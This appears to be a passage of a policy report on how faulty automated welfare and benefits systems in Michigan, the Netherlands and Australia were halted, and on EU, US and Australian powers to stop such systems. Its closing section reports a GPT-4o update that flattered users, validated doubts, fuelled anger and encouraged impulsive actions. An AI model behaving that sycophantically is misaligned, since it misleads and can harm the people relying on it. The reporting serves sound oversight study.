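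People often quote an error rate of 93% for the automated findings, but that figure comes from the 22,427 cases reviewed in 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the exact number of reversals among them as 20,965. Once the agency had reviewed all 40,195 automated findings, the rate was 85%. If the 2016 cases are all included in that total, the rate for the remaining ones was considerably lower:

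(0.85 × 40,195 − 20,965) ÷ (40,195 − 22,427) ≈ 0.74

The agency may have started with the weakest cases, or its reviewers may have become stricter. Either way, 85% is the right figure to compare with 44%.

A claimant could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. Reviewers asked whether she had been overpaid and, if so, whether she had intended fraud. According to the agency, most of the people it cleared had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but without intending fraud. So the software may have been fairly good at spotting overpayments but very bad at identifying fraud. However, the agency was reviewing its own decisions and had an interest in finding that the money was owed.

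The whole difference between 85% and 44% can't be attributed to the investigators, because cases weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. Contact could have helped staff drop weak accusations before they became findings, which would be a benefit of review. But the claimants staff could reach may also have had different kinds of cases from those they couldn't. The comparison also leaves out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals, and the agency didn't say how many were in each group.

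If the investigators did cause the whole difference, they would have cut the error rate roughly in half. That is a large improvement, but more than two in five of the findings they handled would still have been wrong.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter, which helps explain why so many errors remained.

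Robodebt used nearly the same calculation as Michigan's system to create debts. In Michigan, the calculation could make someone who lost her job partway through a quarter appear to have worked during the weeks she claimed benefits, so it also led to accusations of fraud.

The agency made about 4,950 of the reversals because of wage averaging, a third of all the staff-assisted cases reviewed by then. It reversed only about 13% of the cases for all other reasons combined. An investigator who followed the agency's practice of averaging wages would have repeated the error however carefully she read the file. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and the agency then reversed these findings unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages.

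Staff also missed errors they might have caught. In 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and got new information, which suggests that some investigators had decided too early. In another 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file.

Adding reviewers to a faulty system therefore probably helps with errors that a phone call or a missing document can expose, but it does little about a faulty rule that the reviewers also apply. In Michigan, removing that kind of error required a decision about the rule by a body with authority over the agency.

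### SyRI

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government tool for detecting benefit, allowance and tax fraud. The social affairs ministry devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to list suspects, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* describes the neighbourhoods it targeted as poor and marginalised.

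A court had the power to stop SyRI. Seven parties, including the Dutch Lawyers' Committee for Human Rights, sued the state in The Hague. The docket number dates from 2018, so the case probably took about two years. On 5 February 2020 the court held that the law governing SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (The Hague District Court, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

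The court had to weigh the government's interest in finding fraud against the intrusion on people's privacy. It found that interest too weak to justify the intrusion, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*, a summary by a network of human rights groups. The court also received a brief from Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, who warned that SyRI could threaten the rights of the poorest people in particular.

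The court was assessing legislation, so the case didn't depend on how many people SyRI had wrongly listed. This makes human rights law useful against systems whose mistakes are hard to count. People who don't know they are on a list can't complain about it, so there may be few complaints even if the list has many errors, but a lawsuit against the legislation can go ahead before they find out.

The disadvantage of such a ruling is that it doesn't establish how accurate the system was, which people it wrongly placed under suspicion or what the government owes them. There is no known compensation scheme for people on SyRI's lists.

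ESCR-Net and the American Society of International Law (ASIL) write that the court ordered the government to stop using SyRI, while the court wrote in its own summary that the legislation violates the Convention. The result for SyRI was much the same, since the government could hardly keep using it without a valid law. The difference could matter for later systems, because a ruling against one law leaves parliament free to write another with better safeguards.

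The law had been in place for more than five years by then. The ruling may also have influenced the Dutch benefits office, which formally halted its own risk model five months later, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, before fully relying on it. The city had been working on the model since 2021 to pick out social assistance applications that needed further investigation. Officials knew about earlier scandals and thought they could prevent fraud while protecting applicants' rights.

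The city took more precautions than most governments. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation that investigated the project, writes that the city brought in academics and consultants and chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque ones. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. When early tests showed ethnic bias, the city adjusted the model to reduce it.

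The city then ran a pilot on live applications. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the developers had trained the model on past cases. It used 15 pieces of data about each application to estimate which ones were more likely to need further investigation, and an employee of the city's enforcement department then checked those applications. The city had analysed the model for bias on characteristics such as age, nationality and country of birth. It planned to decide at the end of the pilot whether this way of working was better for the people of Amsterdam.

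The city scrapped the model after a pilot with poor results. Some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which supported the reporting. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model was no more effective than the city's caseworkers.

Amsterdam's experience shows how hard it can be to fix a biased model. The developers found a bias, corrected it and still got biased results when they ran the model on real applications. This may be because they could balance the model only on past applicants. If later applicants differ in age, family situation or income, a model that treated groups equally in testing can treat them unequally in use. Without a pilot, the city might have believed it had solved the problem.

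The pilot also made the model easy to abandon. The city had said in advance that it would decide at the end, so stopping didn't require anyone to admit to a scandal. Caseworkers could go on choosing whom to investigate, as before.

It's less clear how much the city was willing to give up for fairness. Smart Check was biased and did not outperform the caseworkers, so the city lost little by dropping it. The decision would have been harder if the model had been biased but caught far more fraud. A supporter of such models could also object that caseworkers have biases too, which are harder to measure than a model's. That objection supports measuring caseworkers' biases as well, but it does little to justify keeping a model that performs no better than they do.

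The pilot used real applications, so any bias could have harmed applicants, though the employee's check may have protected some of them. No applicants are known to have been compensated.

### How Australia's benefit cancellations became unlawful

People who receive unemployment payments in Australia usually have to look for work and attend appointments. Since July 2018, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) has enforced these requirements through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of escalating penalties run largely by software. Someone who repeatedly misses requirements without a valid reason can enter a "penalty zone". There, the first failure costs them one week's payment and the second costs two. After a third, their payment is cancelled, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

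Before April 2022, the law said officials "must" impose the penalty of cancellation if a person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". Even when there was no reasonable excuse, officials now had to decide whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be, for instance, if someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, looked at every case but still decided only whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official recorded that she didn't, the software immediately cancelled her payment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) concludes that these cancellations were unlawful, because the law now also required someone to consider whether to cancel, and nobody did.

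The system made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), 46% of those people were First Nations Australians, who averaged 16% of the people using the main employment service over nearly the same period.

The mistake began while officials were drafting the amendment. DEWR's policy staff thought its lawyers knew that the software cancelled payments automatically, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording would require. When Services Australia saw a draft in April 2021, it asked about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". The agencies met within days, DEWR assured Services Australia that the bill was meant to support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

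Later checks didn't catch the mistake either. Both agencies reviewed the quality of individual decisions but assumed the process itself was lawful, so a cancellation that followed the process would pass. Much the same happened with the investigators in Michigan who averaged wages, except that here both the decision-makers and the checkers relied on the wrong rule.

### From warning to pause

DEWR learned of the problem by chance in September 2023, when outside lawyers advising it on a separate matter pointed out that the cancellations might be unlawful.

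The department's head, the secretary, had the power to pause the cancellations but didn't do so for almost ten months. DEWR took nearly six weeks to formally request legal advice and received a draft in March 2024. The secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July, before the advice became final in September.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have acted on the initial warning, but thought the department knew enough to act by March 2024. If the cancellations came at an even rate, there were about 36 a month, so acting on the draft would have prevented more than 100. The Ombudsman wrote that DEWR had apparently chosen to pass the risk to job seekers. The criticism seems fair, since pausing a penalty costs the government little, while someone who loses four weeks of income support may be unable to pay rent.

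The pause covered only cancellations for persistent failures. The department later found problems with other penalties and paused them too. DEWR gives the dates of all five pauses and lists what has since resumed.

| Paused on | Decisions | Status after 26 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 July 2024 | Cancelling payments for persistent failures | Still paused |
| 24 September 2024 | Cancelling payments when someone whose payment is suspended doesn't re-engage within four weeks | Resumed |
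| 5 March 2025 | Cancelling payments, or imposing a waiting period, when someone leaves a job voluntarily or loses it through misconduct | Still paused |
| 6 March 2025 | Reducing payments for persistent failures | Still paused |
| 5 July 2025 | Suspending or cancelling payments for refusing suitable work | Suspensions resumed, cancellations still paused |

The July 2024 pause did not cover cancellations under the four-week rule, so the software wrongly cancelled another 45 people's payments under that rule before the department paused those decisions too. When DEWR announced the March 2025 pauses, ACOSS, the Australian Council of Social Service, said the newly disclosed failures affected more than 10,000 people and called for the whole framework to be removed.

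DEWR was also slow to tell people that it had stopped the cancellations, which made the halt less useful to those who still feared one. It made no public announcement in July 2024 and didn't brief the Ombudsman until 27 November. In February 2025, Services Australia sent at least one job seeker a letter warning that another failure could lead to cancellation, although no such cancellation had been possible for seven months.

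### Repair, restart and compensation

The framework was difficult to fix. DEWR's technical staff had found an error in April 2020 that kept people in the penalty zone for too long, and they later found another with the same effect. The two errors affected 1,165 people. The department released the fixes only in August and September 2023, more than three years after finding the first error. The fixes caused a new error, which applied 99 incorrect penalties to 73 people. In June 2025, the consultancy Deloitte finished reviewing the software and couldn't give any assurance that the software's decisions were sound.

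In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Simon Duggan, the department's head in 2026, promised to lift each pause only once he was satisfied that the process and the software would follow the law. He had earlier told a Senate committee that some parts needed more time because they were complex, Shepparton News reported.

On 26 October 2026, the department resumed two kinds of decision: suspending the payments of people who refuse suitable work, and cancelling suspended payments if people don't re-engage or give a valid reason within four weeks. Before restarting, it cleared everyone's recorded failures and lifted all active suspensions. It corrected how the software calculates the four weeks and rewrote the notices to explain what people must do. People now have five business days to fix a problem before a suspension begins.

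The penalties that require an official's discretion are still paused. The government has promised human involvement in important parts of these decisions, and DEWR expects the penalties to resume in early 2027. Part of the remedy is therefore more case-by-case review, which makes sense here because the law requires someone to consider each person's circumstances. It will work only if officials have the time and information to do so. The Ombudsman found that the private employment services, which make many of the earlier decisions, often gave Services Australia too little information about job seekers.

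The restart is controversial. The Australian Greens' *Employment services "punishment without trial" is back* (2026) objects to bringing the penalties back at all. Duggan holds that the department is responsible for running the system Parliament enacted, and for running it lawfully. These views conflict less than they appear to, because the department can repair unlawful decisions, but Parliament would have to decide whether people should face the penalties at all.

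DEWR first contacted the affected people in June 2025, 11 months after the pause. It decided to compensate only those whose payments it would have continued if it had used its discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025, it had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, an average of about A$1,445 each, and had recommended compensation for 47 others. About 300 of the 964 affected people had been neither repaid nor recommended for compensation.

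The Ombudsman considered this approach unfair. People who disagreed with the result, or who had suffered further losses, had to find evidence from up to three years earlier because of the government's mistake. The department's reasoning has some logic, since a lawful decision might still have gone against some of them. But nobody made that decision at the time, and it is hard to work out years later how an official would have used their discretion. In October 2026 the department began inviting people to claim for a wider group of incorrect cancellations, including for non-financial losses.

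### Comparing triggers and delays

| System | Who stopped it | What led to the halt | How long it had run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiDAS | The state agency | Probably public criticism | 22 months |
| SyRI | A court | A human rights lawsuit | More than five years after the ministry devised it |
| Smart Check | The city | Its own pilot results | Only a pilot |
| Targeted Compliance Framework | The department's head | A chance remark by outside lawyers, then legal advice | 27 months after the law changed |

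To stop a faulty system, somebody with authority has to learn of the fault and then act on it, and either step can cause delay. In Australia, the cancellations continued for about 17 months before the lawyers' warning and almost ten months after it. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay, but the second depended on the department's willingness to act before it was certain.

Amsterdam kept both parts short by looking for bias from the start and setting a time to decide. It was the only one of the four cases where the people running the system found the decisive evidence. There is no record in any of the cases of front-line staff prompting the halt by overriding decisions. Lawyers prompted the halt in two of the four, although in Australia they were looking for something else.

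The type of evidence affected how much the authorities learned about the fault. The SyRI ruling ended a system without establishing how many mistakes it had made. Michigan stopped MiDAS's automatic fraud findings in 2015 and worked out their error rate only afterwards, by rechecking tens of thousands of cases. These cases support halting early when the halt does little harm, because the agency can count the errors later. If Michigan had waited for the final figures, MiDAS would have kept issuing fraud findings for two more years.

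### The faults nobody found

These cases can show what happens once somebody decides to stop a system, but not how often faulty systems get stopped, because faults that nobody noticed leave no record. Each case is known only because somebody found the fault, a person with authority acted on it, and the public heard about it.

Many government systems have probably never been tested for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that Rotterdam had never tested whether its own fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. If Amsterdam had not tested Smart Check either, the system might still be running with no known fault.

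The known delays also likely understate how long faulty systems run, because they leave out systems that haven't been stopped. Suppose ten systems develop a fault on the same day. Officials stop three of them after one, two and three years, and the other seven are still running after ten. The average delay for the three stopped systems is two years, but the faults in all ten have already lasted an average of 7.6 years.

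The known cases are also somewhat biased in the other direction, because an agency that quietly fixes a fault in its first week, or drops a bad model before anyone outside hears of it, won't appear in a list of scandals. Journalists could study Smart Check in detail only because Amsterdam released several versions of the model and its results after a public records request. Nobody knows how many systems are halted quietly, so we can't tell from the known cases whether governments usually catch their faulty systems or miss them.

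## Which powers does the law give over single decisions, and which over whole systems?

Many laws provide powers over both single decisions and whole systems, but give them to different people. Someone affected by a decision can usually only ask for that decision to be reviewed. The power to stop or change a system mostly belongs to regulators, the organisation that runs it, or the company that built it. Some of the newest powers don't apply yet, and others don't cover simple software like Robodebt's.

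### EU data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions but allows them if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require them to include human review. This matters for public benefits, because the government can write the law that authorises its own system.

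A person challenging a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR has to show that no human really made it, but not that it was wrong. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score. That makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on a machine's conclusion. The ruling probably wouldn't have helped the parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal much, because officials decided their cases without seeing the risk score.

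Article 58 gives national data protection authorities power over the processing itself. They can demand information, carry out audits and order an organisation to change how it uses personal data. They can also limit the processing temporarily or permanently, or ban it. In practice, a ban stops any system that depends on that processing. An authority can act on a complaint or on its own initiative.

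Italy's data protection authority used this power against ChatGPT in March 2023. Ten days after a data leak, and with limited evidence, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data while it investigated. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes.

An authority has to connect the fault to a breach of data protection law. The Dutch regulator could do that for the risk model's nationality indicator, but not for the strict repayment rule, which was a matter of benefits law.

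### What the AI Act allows, and from when

The EU AI Act divides its powers among more parties. The provider is the company that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Each EU country also has market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules on products sold there.

| Article | Who acts | On what evidence | What they can or must do | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
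| 14 | People assigned to oversee a high-risk system | Their own judgement while it runs | Disregard or reverse an output, or interrupt the system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 20 | The provider | Reason to consider that the system breaks the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | The deployer | Reason to consider that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed | Suspend its use and inform the provider and the authority | December 2027 or August 2028 |
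| 79 | A market surveillance authority | Sufficient reason to evaluate the system, then a finding that it breaks the Act | Order correction, withdrawal or recall, and restrict or ban the system if that fails | August 2026 |
| 93 | The European Commission | A breach of the rules for general-purpose models, or serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | Request safety measures, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | August 2026 |

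The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), less than a week before the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to the regulation's opening recitals, the EU postponed the rules because of delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

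The amended *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 14, 20 and 26. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. Systems already in use may have longer. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their older high-risk systems comply.

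In December 2026, therefore, the Act doesn't yet require a high-risk system to have an override or a stop button, or require its provider or deployer to stop it when something seems wrong. National authorities and the Commission already have their powers, but Article 79 depends on a breach of the Act, and most of the rules that a benefits or hiring system could break have been postponed. An authority can still act against practices that the Act prohibits, which from 2 December 2026 include certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

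### How the AI Act's powers fit together

Article 14 mainly regulates design, requiring the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer largely decides how far their authority extends. For example, the housing agency could give an officer a stop button but require her to call her manager before pressing it.

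The deployer must suspend a system once it has "reason to consider" that the system poses a risk, even without proof. The rule could matter most to an organisation that tends to wait for certainty, as Australia's employment department did with its unlawful benefit cancellations. But the deployer itself decides whether it has reason to be concerned, and it may already have budgeted for the savings from using the system.

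When a deployer suspends a system, it protects only the people whose cases it handles. If 30 cities use the same software and one suspends it, the other 29 can keep using it until the provider or an authority steps in. Article 26 is meant to address this by requiring the deployer to report the risk. The provider must then investigate the cause with that deployer.

A market surveillance authority that finds a breach can give the company at most 15 working days to fix or withdraw the system. If the company doesn't, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. If neither the Commission nor another country's authority objects within three months, the other countries must take matching measures. Article 82 also allows an authority to order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. This power would be useful against harms the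 drafters didn't foresee, but it too depends on the postponed rules about which systems count as high-risk.

People affected by a system can complain to these authorities under Article 85. The authority must take complaints into account in its work but doesn't have to correct the decisions behind them, so a complaint mainly alerts it to possible errors. Someone who wants their own case changed still has to use the GDPR or the ordinary appeal route.

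Article 93 applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and may each support thousands of separate systems. The model behind a chatbot is one example. The AI Office, part of the Commission, can evaluate a model when the Office lacks the information to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may then request that the provider reduce the risk or take the model off the market. The Act calls this a request, but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

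There is no known case of an authority withdrawing a system under Article 79, or of the Commission using Article 93. Both powers were only four months old in December 2026, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about whether anyone will use them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

### The American rule on discontinuing AI

The US federal government has a more direct rule for its own agencies, set out in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Vought issued this memorandum, M-25-21, as director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. It replaced a 2024 memorandum, and no later replacement is known.

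It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, housing, credit, health or access to government services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight. It must also offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate".

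Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following the minimum practices for high-impact AI. If a use doesn't meet them, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality".

The memorandum connects the two levels of control more closely than the European rules do. If an agency should offer human review of its AI-assisted decisions but doesn't, it has to stop using the AI for all of them. Adding a reviewer doesn't take a system out of the memorandum's scope, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. By contrast, the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply when there is real human involvement in the decision.

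Agencies enforce the rule on themselves, which weakens it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year and report it to the budget office within 30 days. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer certifies them, and the rules don't cover national security systems or the intelligence agencies. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system can't rely on it in court.

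Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver, but the section on high-impact AI doesn't require a summary for each system they discontinue. It may be easier to find out which systems an agency exempted than which it discontinued, and no discontinuation under the rule is publicly known.

### Simple software can escape these rules

The American memorandum doesn't count software as AI if only human-written rules define its behaviour. The preamble to the EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. Officials wrote Robodebt's averaging rule themselves, so neither would have covered it. They also wouldn't cover a simple matching rule like the housing agency's. The Dutch risk model would be much more likely to count as AI because it learned its weights from past cases.

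The exclusion is partly justified, because people can read and check a written rule, while a trained model may behave in ways its developers didn't expect. But Robodebt's rule was easy to understand, and it still produced false debts for years. The GDPR doesn't have this gap, since it covers automated processing of personal data by any method.

Carney has a different objection to laws that impose stronger duties on "high-risk" systems. In welfare, he argues, small mistakes repeated over many cases can add up to enormous harm. A regulator who looked at one error of a few dollars might call the system low-risk. The AI Act partly avoids this problem because it classifies systems by use, and its high-risk list includes deciding who gets essential public benefits. His objection is stronger against schemes that ask an agency to estimate for itself the harm each use might do.

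### Australia's power to refer systemic problems

Australia has strengthened its tribunal since Robodebt. The Royal Commission's recommendations 20.1 to 20.5 concerned the old tribunal and what departments should have learned from it. The Administrative Review Tribunal took over merits review in October 2024.

The new tribunal's president is also responsible for informing ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council of systemic problems found in the tribunal's cases. The Council, an oversight body that the government revived in 2024, can hold inquiries. An agency has three months to report to the Council on what it has done about a referral, and both the tribunal and the Council must describe referrals in their annual reports.

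The president can make a referral based on a pattern in the tribunal's own cases, without a court ruling, but members of the public can't force one. This power would have helped with Robodebt, when the department received hundreds of rulings one by one and nobody had to answer for all of them together. But the agency only has to reply to a referral. Carney points out that, apart from public embarrassment, nothing guarantees that it will meet the deadline or fix the problem.

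The tribunal can also send an important case to a panel of senior members, whose rulings most other members must consider in later cases. But second-tier social security hearings are no longer public, so outsiders depend more on what the tribunal chooses to publish. It finalised 4,358 social security cases in its first eight and a half months, and by the end of July 2025 it had published 104 social security decisions, about one for every 42 cases.

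### The first referral

The first referral, dated 16 December 2024, was about income apportionment. A person's pay period often overlaps two of the fortnights for which they receive benefits. For years, Services Australia's software unlawfully divided the pay between the two fortnights according to the number of days in each. Carney estimates that this caused at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments.

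Suppose a cleaner earns A$1,000 over two weeks. The first week falls in one benefit fortnight and the second in the next, when she is paid. Her records don't show which days she worked. The simplified income test used earlier for Robodebt, with its A$150 allowance and 50-cent reduction, gives:

cut if the pay is divided = 2 × (A$500 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$350

cut if it counts when received = (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425

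If her pay were divided, she would receive A$75 too much and might have to repay it years later. People with other work patterns received too little. The sums were small each fortnight but added up over long periods.

Carney thinks the tribunal identified and referred the problem admirably quickly. The response was less impressive. The three months ended in mid-March 2025, and on 31 March the Council declined to hold an inquiry. The courts settled the legal question instead. A majority of the Full Federal Court disagreed with the tribunal about how to correct the errors, and in 2026 the High Court dismissed an appeal from the Full Court's decision. If officials know when income was received but can't tell when it was earned, they must count it in the fortnight it was received. Parliament dealt with the past mistakes through retrospective legislation and a compensation scheme that Carney calls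 arbitrary.

Officials suspended recovery of the affected overpayments reasonably promptly, but Carney credits this to the tribunal's 2024 ruling rather than the referral. The Department of Social Services had published a statement on the issue in October, almost two months before the referral, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman had already reported on apportionment in August 2023. The first use of the power therefore doesn't show whether a referral can expose a fault that nobody in government has acknowledged. The tribunal neither detected nor referred the unlawful benefit cancellations that outside lawyers noticed in 2023, although it lacked the power for most of that period.

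Even a clear finding may not change a system. The UK government refused to redesign Universal Credit, its main benefit for working-age people, after adverse findings about a similar problem with the timing of earnings. It argued successfully that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

### What counts as a decision

A tribunal can review only a decision, which in Australia generally means the final result of a process. This excludes some automated steps with serious consequences. The Job Seeker Classification Instrument, for example, is a statistical tool that sorts unemployed people into levels of employment support. They have to meet the requirements of their assigned level to keep their payments, but they can't ask the tribunal to review the classification. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the tool.

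Carney would let people challenge that classification, but not a tool that only selects people for investigation. He reasons that being selected by an algorithm harms a person no more than being selected by a human investigator, and that a regulator should check such tools for bias instead. This is sensible for bias, since you can't tell from one person's file whether a model treats groups unequally. But in the Netherlands, new applicants selected by the risk model sometimes waited months for their benefits. If selection delays a payment, there is a good argument for letting the person challenge the selection.

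### The missing auditor

The Royal Commission made two recommendations about automation in general. In Recommendation 17.1, it asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. People affected should have a clear way to seek review, departments should explain in plain language how the automation works, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. In Recommendation 17.2, the Commission asked the government to consider creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical side and their fairness.

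Neither was in place by mid-2026. The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper in November 2024 and spoke to 46 organisations, but Carney criticises the paper for overlooking monitoring and enforcement. In July 2026 the government promised a framework for federal agencies, led by the Attorney-General, but gave little detail. That year it also set up an AI Safety Institute, whose enforcement powers Carney describes as unclear.

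A smaller change, an amendment to the Privacy Act, takes effect on 10 December 2026. It requires organisations to say in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. They don't have to explain how the program works, so a person would learn from the policy that software had calculated her debt, but not that it had averaged her income.

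An auditor could look for faults without waiting for a complaint. That would be a big advantage over the tribunal, which saw only a tiny share of the Robodebt debts. As worded, though, recommendation 17.2 would create a body that investigates systems but might lack the power to stop them. The Ombudsman had much the same limitation during Robodebt. Carney wants a regulator that can enforce its findings. He favours a proposal by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng for a single body that would review individual cases and continually monitor the systems behind them.

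For now, agencies mostly supervise themselves. In February 2025, Services Australia promised to immediately pause any system that stopped meeting the agency's assurance and governance requirements. The agency wrote those requirements and decides whether a system meets them.

### The aged-care tool that assessors can't override

Australia has also removed case-by-case control over how much government-funded help an older person receives at home. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined this under the Support at Home programme. A trained assessor talks to the person and records details of her health, mobility and circumstances. An algorithm then assigns her to one of eight levels of ongoing support. The assessor can't change the level, even if it seems clearly wrong.

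According to an internal note released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026), officials called assessment delegates decide the classification under section 78 of the Aged Care Act. But they must follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules made under the Act, and in practice they rely on the information recorded in the tool. Delegates are therefore formally responsible for the result but cannot choose a different one, so they lack the causal power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight.

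Earlier guidance, from May 2025, allowed assessors to accept or adjust the tool's results, according to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025). But a Senate inquiry later heard that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That budget came out in May 2024, so if the testimony is right, the guidance still included a power that the government had decided about a year earlier to remove. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of the group's intentions (HelloCare, 2026).

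The government defends the tool by saying that people still provide the information. When an independent MP asked in February 2026 whether the reforms amounted to "robo aged care", the aged-care minister, Sam Rae, answered that the algorithm relies on what assessors document (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The department also says that the tool follows published rules and isn't AI. A fixed formula treats people with the same recorded needs alike, whereas assessors who could override it might be more generous in one town than another. But the formula can't account for a need that the form doesn't ask about, even if the assessor understands that need well.

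Reviews seem to have the same limitation. In The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt*, the independent MP Kate Chaney writes that a departmental reviewer or the tribunal can only order another assessment, after which the tool decides again. It is unclear from the department's note whether the tribunal is this restricted, though a tribunal that stands in for the original official would normally have to apply the same rules. If Chaney is right, someone could win a review and still get the same result from the tool. Chaney adds that the agency running Australia's disability insurance scheme plans a similar system for calculating support, also without an override.

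The department has since added a way to escalate disputed cases, but assessors still can't alter the classification, according to Liao in Aged Care Guide. It also added a function that lets assessors reopen and amend an assessment, which sector experts call a "workaround" in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. In June 2026 the opposition's health and aged-care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, championed a bill to restore the override, HelloCare (2026) reports.

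The editing function helps if an assessor ticked the wrong box. It helps much less if the answers are right and the formula is wrong, unless the assessor changes accurate answers until the tool gives the level she wants. The department would then have a false record of the person's needs, and its figures would make the assessments look unreliable when the formula was at fault.

Overrides would make the formula's errors easier to detect. If assessors often raised the level for people with dementia, the department could check whether the formula gave dementia too little weight. The government can correct the formula for everyone by changing the rules that contain it, but by removing the override it gave up one of the simplest ways of finding out when a correction is needed.

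## How have AI developers used their power to halt, withdraw or retrain models?

AI developers can stop, replace or retrain their own models without waiting for a regulator or a court. In 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew an update within days of releasing it. In 2026 it paused some training twice and shelved a planned release. Its competitor Anthropic also paused some training and testing that year. The US government also forced two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days.

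### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on standard questions about subjects such as maths and coding, and on its personality. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the update while OpenAI tracked their ratings and how they used it. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the model.

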